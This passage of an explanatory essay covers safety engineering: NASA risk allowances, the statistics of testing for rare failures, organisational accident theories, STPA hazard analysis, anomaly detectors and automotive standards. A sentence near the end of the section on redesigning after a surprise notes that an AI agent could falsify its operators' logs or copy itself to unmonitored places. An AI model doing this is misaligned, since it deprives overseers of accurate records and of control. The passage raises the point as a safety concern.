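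The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That may be true of the exact number, but NASA knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call these risks "underappreciated" rather than unknown. They estimate that just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted from what was known then.

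Other rockets show a similar pattern. Across 19 launch systems first flown between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. For the early Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which were developed in a great hurry, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was ten times the known risk. For the American Delta, the two were about equal, because Delta was developed from Thor, an older rocket whose early failures had already exposed many of the faults.

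NASA's System Safety Handbook turns this history into a margin. Designers estimate the known risk, then add an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks that depends on how the system was developed:

| Type of system | Allowance, as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 operating cycles, with risk levelled off | 0 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | About 1 |
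| New technology or tight coupling, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | About 4 |
| Well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety a low priority | Up to 9 |

Suppose that NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew on a new vehicle that falls in the third row. The total risk is the known risk plus four times that amount, so the known risk, as calculated, must be no higher than 1 in 500. "Tight coupling" means that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this property made accidents normal in some complex technologies.

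The allowance corrects for the usual optimism, but the multiples are rough. Benjamin and colleagues had no original risk assessments for most of the rockets, so they inferred the known and unknown parts from failure records, and they acknowledge that other methods give quite different initial failure rates. The multiples also assume that the unknown risk rises and falls with the known risk. That is reasonable when engineers make general improvements, such as better control-room displays, but not when they fix one narrow fault. The method offers little help with a technology that has no comparable predecessors, because engineers have no record from which to choose a multiple.

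NASA's more recent guidance relies less on a single number. In *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025) ask each programme to state how much risk it will tolerate and then argue from evidence that it is staying within that level. They ask for this because nobody can directly verify the probability of an accident without flying many equivalent missions.

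### How little a clean test proves

For very rare failures, the number of missions or hours required is enormous. Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After a clean run, a tester can reject any rate that would have made such a run unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

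With 95% confidence, a thousand hours without failure rules out only failure rates higher than about one in 330 hours.

Aviation rules commonly require a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail. But to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

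Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993. They calculated that a system that just met a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing.

Testers could instead fix each fault as it appeared, measure how the failure rate fell, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Large faults tend to show up first, and each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite research showing that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an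 error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If the assessor starts from a particular kind of ignorance, then after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must already have observed a billion. The same starting belief gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n, so the two methods agree here.

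Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the upper bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, their makers would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

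Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, with only about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance. If one death occurred, the distance needed for the same conclusion would rise to about 435 million miles. Companies can measure the rate of less serious crashes much sooner because those happen more often.

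All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same and that the test resembles real use. A self-driving car's makers may change its software many times in 12 years. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse the system could become. Strictly, the count of clean miles should start again after each change, unless engineers have good evidence that the change was harmless.

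### Evidence other than testing

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that evidence counts as extra hours of failure-free testing. If a new flight computer closely resembles one that has run for ten million hours without failure, an assessor might credit it with half of those hours. Five million hours is far more than any feasible test could provide, but it is still only 1/200 of a billion hours. The assessor also has to justify the credit, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

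A good record for a development method helps even less. If a company has used a method ten times and succeeded every time, and the assessor had no earlier view of the method, the estimated chance of success next time is 11/12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the product misses its target, which is far too high for an airliner. Combining this record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

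Simpler designs can change how much evidence is needed. Engineers can leave a complicated control system in charge of normal operation and add a small, separate protection system that shuts the plant down when something goes wrong. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection as well. Testers can realistically demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000, which by the 3/n rule takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

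Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that computers now run such simulations quickly. The main doubt is then about the test's quality rather than its length, including whether the simulated emergencies are realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea that their earlier paper had set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

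A small protection system is also easier to check by mathematical proof, but the proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. A protection system also needs measurements that reveal danger. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to monitor a reactor core. A delivery robot has no equally simple measurement that shows whether it has mistaken a red light for a green one.

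Another option is to use diverse channels, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the system runs them every second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together in any hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't fail independently, the chance could be as high as one in 100.

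Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Using diverse versions still improves reliability, but engineers can't easily tell by how much. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

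A more promising arrangement pairs a complex main channel with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed that engineers can bound the pair's failure probability by multiplying the main channel's failure probability by the probability that the backup is imperfect. If each is 1 in 1,000, the pair would fail at most once in a million demands. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the final calculation as "pure arithmetic". Justifying the 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has a fault is the difficult part.

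Cautious Bayesian methods use the same idea of possible perfection. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can support, rather than a full set, and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a program has no dangerous faults and claims to know nothing about how often it would fail if it had some. After a test with no failures, the chance that the program fails during an equally long period is at most about 2.6%, instead of 50%, rising to at most about 7%, instead of 91%, over a period ten times as long.

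This one modest belief yields a large gain, but an assessor has to justify it before the test, and it suits some systems much better than others. A short shut-down program could plausibly be free of faults, but a vision model known to misread some signals is not, so its assessor has to rely on evidence about how often it fails and what happens when it does.

The aviation record gives some support to engineers who rely on careful methods when they cannot prove a failure rate in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that its systems met their safety requirements. The accidents came from earlier mistakes, such as wrong requirements or missed hazards. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make an automatic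 system push the aircraft's nose down.

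## 1984 onward: keeping a system safe while its surroundings change

A risk estimate describes a system as it was when engineers made the estimate, but the staff, equipment and surroundings change afterwards. From the 1980s, sociologists and engineers argued about whether careful organisations could keep dangerous technology safe through such changes, or whether some systems would have a serious accident no matter who ran them.

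### Complexity and tight coupling

Charles Perrow took the pessimistic side in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident. He sorted systems by tight coupling, which lets a failure spread quickly, and by complexity, which lets parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled but simple system, since engineers can easily understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take an absent colleague's class. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

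Perrow argued that small failures in such a plant will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards. Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even though they are rare. Trying harder would not prevent them, so he wanted society to redesign or scale back the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, and to abandon some of them.

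Perrow himself considered this kind of accident much rarer than the ordinary kind, in which a component fails or somebody makes a large, avoidable mistake. He classed Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as ordinary accidents. His theory therefore explains Three Mile Island better than it explains the worst disasters of the period.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that Perrow's theory wrongly predicts which industries are dangerous. Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He rated mining as much simpler, but it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they had accidents.

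Leveson and her colleagues think Perrow was mistaken to rate whole industries for complexity and coupling, because engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design is. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. They accept Perrow's point that backup devices add complexity and can encourage people to take risks. NASA launched Challenger partly because each joint had a second O-ring, which failed along with the first. But Leveson and her colleagues note that engineers have other options, such as removing the hazard or simplifying the design.

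### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts took a more optimistic view. They studied the organisations that ran aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear plants and power grids, where serious accidents seemed surprisingly rare, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, summarises the habits that this research identified. Staff assume that the system can fail in ways they have not yet seen, so they study near misses and take a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They bring in people with different expertise to interpret the same event. A small group always knows what the system is doing, teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

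The last habit addresses a dilemma Perrow raised. A tightly coupled system needs fast decisions from managers at the top, who can see the whole system, but only the operators on the spot can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), high-reliability organisations manage to be both by setting goals and culture centrally and leaving many decisions to the people on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

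Leveson and colleagues reply that this works because the sailor can only choose the safer option. The aircraft flies around again, usually with little other traffic near the carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, a danger the pilot can't foresee. The airport has to deal with it in advance by changing its runways or procedures.

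They also object that the researchers picked organisations with good records and described their habits. This can't show that the habits caused the good records, because organisations with poor records may have had the same habits. The carriers were also operating in peacetime, when the navy could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences, whereas a chemical company loses money whenever it stops production.

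The two sides disagree about how stable an aircraft carrier is. Leveson and colleagues point out that carrier aviation has changed slowly over about 75 years, which gave crews time to learn. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, call flight operations at sea the "least stable environment" they studied. Both could be right, since the weather and the flight deck change by the minute while the technology changes over decades. For a company that changes its software every few weeks, the carrier's slow change in technology is the more important difference.

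The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, and Perrow reports that the high-reliability theory did worse. However, Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader could take the same near misses as evidence of either luck or strong defences. Neither theory is defined clearly enough to establish what would count against it.

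### Preventing and recovering

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, asked how much effort should go into preventing dangers, which he called anticipation, and how much into recovering from them, which he called resilience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually better. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by the American free-market think tank CEI, he reasoned that many of the most serious risks are surprises, and nobody can take specific precautions against a surprise. He also counted wealth as a form of resilience, because richer people can get through a disaster more easily.

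At Fukushima, the sea wall was anticipation, and the air-cooled generator that survived the flood was closer to resilience.

Resilience depends on surviving the first failure with enough left to recover. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum argues that for some catastrophic threats, such as those from AI, making the event less likely may work better than preparing to recover from it. Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm allows for this. The remaining disagreement is about which threats belong in the exception, which people have to decide before they know how bad a threat is.

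### Drift towards the edge

Organisations can also become less safe without any surprise from outside. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) draws on decades of research at a Danish national laboratory to explain why. Managers push for efficiency to keep the company from failing, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to keep their workload bearable. Both groups keep trying small changes, and those that save money or effort tend to stick, so working practice moves towards the point where the work stops being safe. Safety campaigns push the other way, but the pressure for efficiency is constant.

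In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. Lorries routinely carried excess loads, and the ferry took too many passengers. Managers moved the ship to a port where the crew had to dock differently, and also pressed them for time. The people making each decision could not see how far others had already weakened the ship's defences.

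Rasmussen concluded that court reports on Zeebrugge, Flixborough, Bhopal and Chernobyl described this kind of drift, not independent failures that happened to coincide. If so, cost pressure can weaken several safety measures at once, and an analyst who treats those measures as independent in a fault tree would miss this.

Rasmussen also doubted that stricter rules would solve the problem. Workers almost never follow instructions exactly, because the people who write them can't foresee every situation. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule, even if everyone had been breaking it for years. Rasmussen's account explains drift well, but it gives managers no way to measure how close they are to the limit.

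### Safety as a control problem

Rasmussen and Leveson both drew on control engineering. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm as the weather changes by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. In Leveson's approach, people and machines keep a system within safe limits in a similar way, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate.

An accident can happen even if every component works. In 1999, as the Mars Polar Lander was descending, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, as engineers had expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. Leveson and colleagues use this case to distinguish reliability from safety. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, so making each one more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

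*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay about Leveson's book of the same name, explains that a controller must be able to sense what is happening, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. The controller can be software, a company or a regulator. A regulator sets rules for a company, the company sets rules for its operators, and reports go back up the chain. Each level can respond too slowly. Leveson notes that standards can take years to update, by which time the technology may have changed.

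### Keeping a robot out of a thunderstorm

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose a company's delivery robots must not be outdoors in a thunderstorm, because lightning could destroy a robot's electronics and leave it stranded in a road. The company can't stop a storm, but it can control where its robots are when one arrives.

The analysts begin with the **losses** they want to prevent, which here are injury to anyone and destruction of the robot.

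They then define the **hazard** as a robot being outdoors when a storm is less than 10 kilometres away. The company can prevent this state, but once it occurs, whether lightning strikes the robot depends only on chance. The storm itself is not the hazard, because it is not a state of the company's system.

Restating the hazard as a requirement to prevent it gives a **safety constraint**: every robot must be under cover before a storm comes within 10 kilometres. If that constraint is violated, a second one requires any robot caught outside to get off the road.

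The engineers can now calculate when to call the robots back. A robot travels at 6 kilometres an hour and may be 3 kilometres from its depot, so the trip back can take 30 minutes. Waiting at crossings can add five minutes, and the weather map may be ten minutes old. In those 45 minutes, a storm moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres. The company should therefore recall the robots when the map shows a storm 40 kilometres away.

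Some storms form overhead, so forecasters may be able to give only 20 minutes' warning. Delays from the old map and the crossings may take up 15 minutes, and a robot can travel only 500 metres in the remaining five. On days when such storms are likely, the company can keep its robots within 500 metres of shelter or keep them indoors. Keeping them indoors stops deliveries, but it eliminates the hazard for that day, and elimination is the first choice in the usual ranking of controls.

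Next, the analysts draw the **control loops**. Dispatch software sends robots out or recalls them, using storm positions from a weather service and locations reported by the robots. A human supervisor can overrule the software. Managers set the recall distance and judge the supervisor partly on delivery times.

The analysts then go through each command and ask how it could be an **unsafe control action**. STPA gives them four possibilities to check:

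| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The software does not recall a robot as a storm approaches |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe | The supervisor sends a robot out with a storm 25 kilometres away |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software recalls a robot when the map shows the storm at 20 kilometres, perhaps five minutes before it crosses the 10-kilometre limit |
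| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The software cancels the recall when the rain pauses, although lightning is still close |

The last step is to look for causes. The weather feed might freeze while the software treats the old map as current. A robot might lose its phone connection and never receive the recall, or it might reach the depot on time and find the door jammed. The supervisor might assume that the software will recall the robots, while the software's designers assumed that the supervisor would. After a dry summer, supervisors might start ignoring distant storms because nothing bad has happened yet, which is the drift that Rasmussen described.

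Each cause leads to a requirement. If the weather data is more than ten minutes old, the software must act as if a storm were coming. If a robot loses contact, it must head for shelter by itself. An analysis of traffic alone might have led to a requirement to stop and wait for help, but here stopping outdoors would prolong the hazard.

Some risk remains because a storm may move faster than 40 kilometres an hour or form with less than 20 minutes' warning. The analysis at least records the assumed speed and warning time, so the company can compare them with each passing storm and change the distances if either assumption proves wrong.

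### How STPA compares with older methods

STPA can cover causes that nobody has thought of. If Starship's analysts had defined "robot on the crossing against a red light" as a hazard, they could have asked how to limit the harm without first identifying a lit advertisement as a possible cause. But they would still have had to think of the loss, which in Tallinn was passengers falling inside a bus.

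The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students used STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to a car's forward-collision system and got similar results from the two.

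Both studies measured what analysts found on paper, which may not predict how many accidents a company would prevent. STPA also produces no probability, so a company that must show its risk is below one of HSE's limits still needs an estimate from another source. STPA's results depend on which people and organisations the analysts choose to include in the control loops.

### Novelty as a disturbance

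In control engineering, a disturbance is anything that pushes a system away from its intended state, like an open window in a heated room. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) applies this idea to machine learning and counts new objects, new hazards, budget cuts and staff reductions as disturbances. For example, a self-driving car may encounter a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, even though its training data contained none.

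Dietterich still wants engineers to deal with the hazards they know about. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he complains that machine-learning teams usually gather whatever data they can find, often from sources that exist for other purposes. Their statistical guarantees then hold only for situations drawn from the same distribution. He wants them to choose scenarios deliberately, including dangerous ones. In one experiment he describes, a program called AdvSim altered the movements of nearby vehicles in recorded traffic to make a self-driving system crash, and collisions rose by 376%. Retraining on the altered cases brought the collision rate down to 17.7%. That rate is far higher than anyone would expect in normal traffic because AdvSim had searched for difficult situations, but one round of retraining still left many of them unsolved.

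This kind of search covers variations on known situations. To find hazards nobody has listed, Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, as high-reliability organisations do, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt.

Engineers can count some near misses by setting a safety margin around a known hazard, such as two metres between a car and a pedestrian, and recording each time the car enters it. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) describes a near miss that this method would not count, in which a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The jump keeps the pedestrian at least two metres from the car, so the car's software records no problem. To detect the near miss, the software must work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking. Dietterich thinks existing theories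 of causation provide the mathematics for this, but that researchers have yet to develop practical detectors.

### A detector with a guarantee

It is also hard to know how often a system will detect anomalies, because engineers have no labelled examples of things they have never seen. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that guarantees a detection rate under certain assumptions. Its motivating example is software that identifies insects in stream samples for environmental monitoring. One such program could identify only 54 kinds of insect, while the United States has about 1,200 freshwater species, and it would label an unknown insect as one of the 54.

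The method needs two collections of images. One is clean and contains only known insects. The other is a mixture in which some fraction α of the images show unknown insects, although nobody has marked which ones. An ordinary anomaly detector gives every image a score, and stranger images usually score higher. For any score x, let F₀, Fₘ and Fₐ be the shares of known, mixed and unknown insects that score x or lower. Because the mixture contains only known and unknown insects:

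Fₘ = (1 − α)F₀ + αFₐ, so Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) ÷ α

The engineers can measure F₀ and Fₘ. If they know α, they can calculate Fₐ without identifying any unknown insects. They then set the alarm at the highest score for which Fₐ is no more than, say, 5%, so that the alarm catches about 95% of the unknown insects.

Suppose that α is 10%, and that 90% of the clean images and 81.5% of the mixed ones score 0.6 or lower. Then Fₐ is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1, or 5%, so an alarm triggered by scores above 0.6 would catch 95% of the unknown insects and wrongly flag 10% of the known ones. But if the true share of mixed images scoring 0.6 or lower is 82.5%, Fₐ is 15% and the alarm misses three times as many unknown insects, because dividing by α multiplies the measurement error of one percentage point by ten.

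The guarantee therefore needs a lot of data. Liu and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 − δ if each collection contains more than this number of images:

n = ½ ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Here ε is an allowance for sampling error. If engineers set the alarm to catch 95% of unknown insects and want to be 95% sure that it catches at least 90%, they would need about 315,000 images in each collection when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%.

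The method often works with less data than the formula requires. In tests on artificial data with a target of 98%, the detector caught an average of 97.5% of the unknown cases when each collection had 10,000 examples and α was 10%. With 100 examples and an α of 1%, it caught only 71%. On six standard datasets, it wrongly flagged between 3.6% and 26.9% of familiar cases.

The assumptions are harder to satisfy. Engineers must know α or an upper limit on it. In the tests, overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) reports a method for estimating α from data, but the method guarantees only a lower limit, not the upper limit this theorem requires.

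Later unknown cases must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. This may be roughly true for insects in one region's streams. For a delivery robot, the guarantee would cover the kinds of strange object already in its recordings, but not a vehicle that goes on sale next year. Liu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose cases the detector will miss.

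### Detection in practice

Detectors for deep neural networks have a further weakness because these networks learn their own features from images. The features a network learns for telling cats from dogs may not separate either from a fox. In a 2024 talk, Dietterich reported tests in which two standard detectors, applied to a network's internal features, did no better than guessing. A simpler measure, the network's highest class score, did better. Across several benchmarks, it rated a novel image as more suspicious than a familiar one between 73% and 91% of the time.

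Dietterich thinks this measure works because unfamiliar objects activate fewer of the features the network has learned. The network can flag an elephant as new because its head doesn't match anything familiar, without identifying the trunk or tusks as new. For the same reason, a network trained to recognise elephants would probably accept one with wings, since it ignores the wings, and may wrongly flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

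By 2025, Dietterich was calling anomaly detection mature. He attributed major improvements to foundation models, which train on very large and varied datasets and so learn features for many more things. Even if its training data included no Onewheels, such a model may still represent one well enough to distinguish it from a bicycle. He added that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

Even a good detector can raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose one in 10,000 objects a robot encounters is new to it, and its detector flags 95% of new objects and 5% of familiar ones. The detector will raise about 526 false alarms for each new object it catches. If the robot slows down at every alarm, it will deliver very little, and if staff review the alarms, they may stop paying attention.

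An organisation's ability to cope with false alarms depends on how much time it has. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but 2,451 of the system's alarms, or 91%, were false. Dietterich wrote in 2018 that a police force might handle this safely if staff checked every match. An officer with a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, has no time to check. He concluded that organisations should not use AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability.

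### Redesigning after a surprise

Once staff confirm a new hazard, somebody has to change the system. A robot's makers can collect pictures and retrain it if it fails to recognise a new kind of vehicle, but they may have to add a sensor if it can't see around a new kind of obstacle. Dietterich suggests AI could make some repairs itself, such as marking a new danger area for the robot to avoid, while people handle changes to the design.

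Engineers often make a system hard to change by cutting cost and weight until the design has little margin. The system then copes well with the hazards they planned for but badly with others. Dietterich adopts safety researcher David Woods's idea that a resilient system is "poised to adapt", and wants companies to keep the design process "on standby" after launch. This means keeping simulations, test data and engineers available so that a company could reopen an old decision in days. Doing so costs money in quiet years, when the pressures Rasmussen described are likely to make it look like waste.

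In 2021, Dietterich graded AI systems on the skills of a high-reliability organisation. He gave an A for keeping track of a situation, a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising a solution. Today's general-purpose models are much better at diagnosing faults and working out repairs, so the last two grades are out of date.

The same models are harder to keep under control in Leveson's sense. Dietterich pointed out in 2025 that most of them have no defined operational design domain, that the technology changes very often, and that the companies and regulators responsible for their safety are poorly prepared. The 2026 essay on Leveson's book adds that an AI agent can interfere with its own controllers, for example by falsifying the logs its operators rely on or copying itself somewhere they don't monitor. The company in the example needed only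 accurate data and enough time, because a thunderstorm can't alter the weather map. The operators of such an agent also have to protect their data from the agent itself.

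## Since 2017: what a self-driving car must control and what it may assume

A company can keep its delivery robots indoors during a thunderstorm, but the designers of a self-driving car cannot control the other people on a public road. They have to decide which dangers the car must handle itself and which they may leave to other people. Designers of ordinary cars leave many of these dangers to the driver.

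### Counting on the driver

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, makes the driver part of the measurement of risk. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction, pair each resulting hazard with a driving situation, and grade the pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
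- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% would.

A table in the standard converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, which requires the strictest design and testing, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

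Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly out of its lane on a motorway. The crash could kill (S3) and motorway driving is common (E4), but nearly every attentive driver would steer back in time (C1). The total is 8, so the system needs level B. If nobody is at the wheel and other drivers can't get out of the way, controllability becomes C3 and the system needs level D for the same fault.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. It points out that a system meeting the standard still carries a level of residual risk that the industry considers acceptable. A hazard that could kill may still get a low rating if it is rare or easy to control. The rating also depends on which other systems still work. A sideways lurch caused by the brakes may rate lower than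 the same lurch caused by the steering, because analysts assume that the driver can still steer.

That assumption fails if the driver is looking at a phone. Becker and colleagues therefore assessed partly automated cars with both attentive and inattentive drivers, since this kind of misuse is foreseeable. They also found that a safeguard that switches the system off when the driver stops paying attention may leave a moment when neither the driver nor the system is steering. Monkhouse likewise concludes that engineers need to re-examine controllability when a person and a machine share the driving.

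When a vehicle has no driver, only people outside it can avert harm. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, studied an unmanned vehicle that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 kilometres an hour. The worst hazard was that it might steer into traffic. At first, keeping it on the hard shoulder required a high rating for the sensors, the software and the steering.

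The engineers then limited how far the steering could turn. A faulty vehicle would enter the traffic lane more slowly, giving approaching drivers more time to react, so the rating for staying behind the line fell to B. The steering limit received the D rating instead, but a limit on an angle is presumably easier to get right than a camera system that finds lane markings. The engineers had also planned to let the vehicle drive around obstacles in the traffic lane, but dropped this because it was too difficult for the project's resources.

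The lower rating still relies on motorway drivers noticing the vehicle and reacting. Stolte and colleagues graded severity and controllability entirely by expert judgement, and they warn that experts can miss scenarios. They expect controllability to be generally very low for a highly automated car with passengers, so designers lose most of the reduction in rating that they used to justify by having a driver.

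ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A car whose parts all work can still pull out in front of a lorry. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wrote in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that even the most functionally safe vehicle "can still crash into everyone and everything" if its decisions are bad. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), addresses hazards from inadequate specifications and performance.

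### Never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance technology. They wanted rules for good driving decisions that engineers could check mathematically. Test driving would take too long, as it would for any very rare failure. They also doubted that simulators could replace it. Even if engineers show that a simulator predicts crashes accurately for one version of the driving software, a new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers might not react as real ones would.

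No set of rules can keep a car out of every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid a crash if the vehicles on both sides swerve into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is not to drive. Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims more narrowly for a car that is never part of the cause of a crash and that makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

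RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light has priority but must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. The fourth rule covers hidden areas such as the gap between two parked vehicles, which the specification in Nolte and colleagues' example left out. A car that assumed the worst about every hidden area would barely move, so here too the designers must decide what might reasonably be there.

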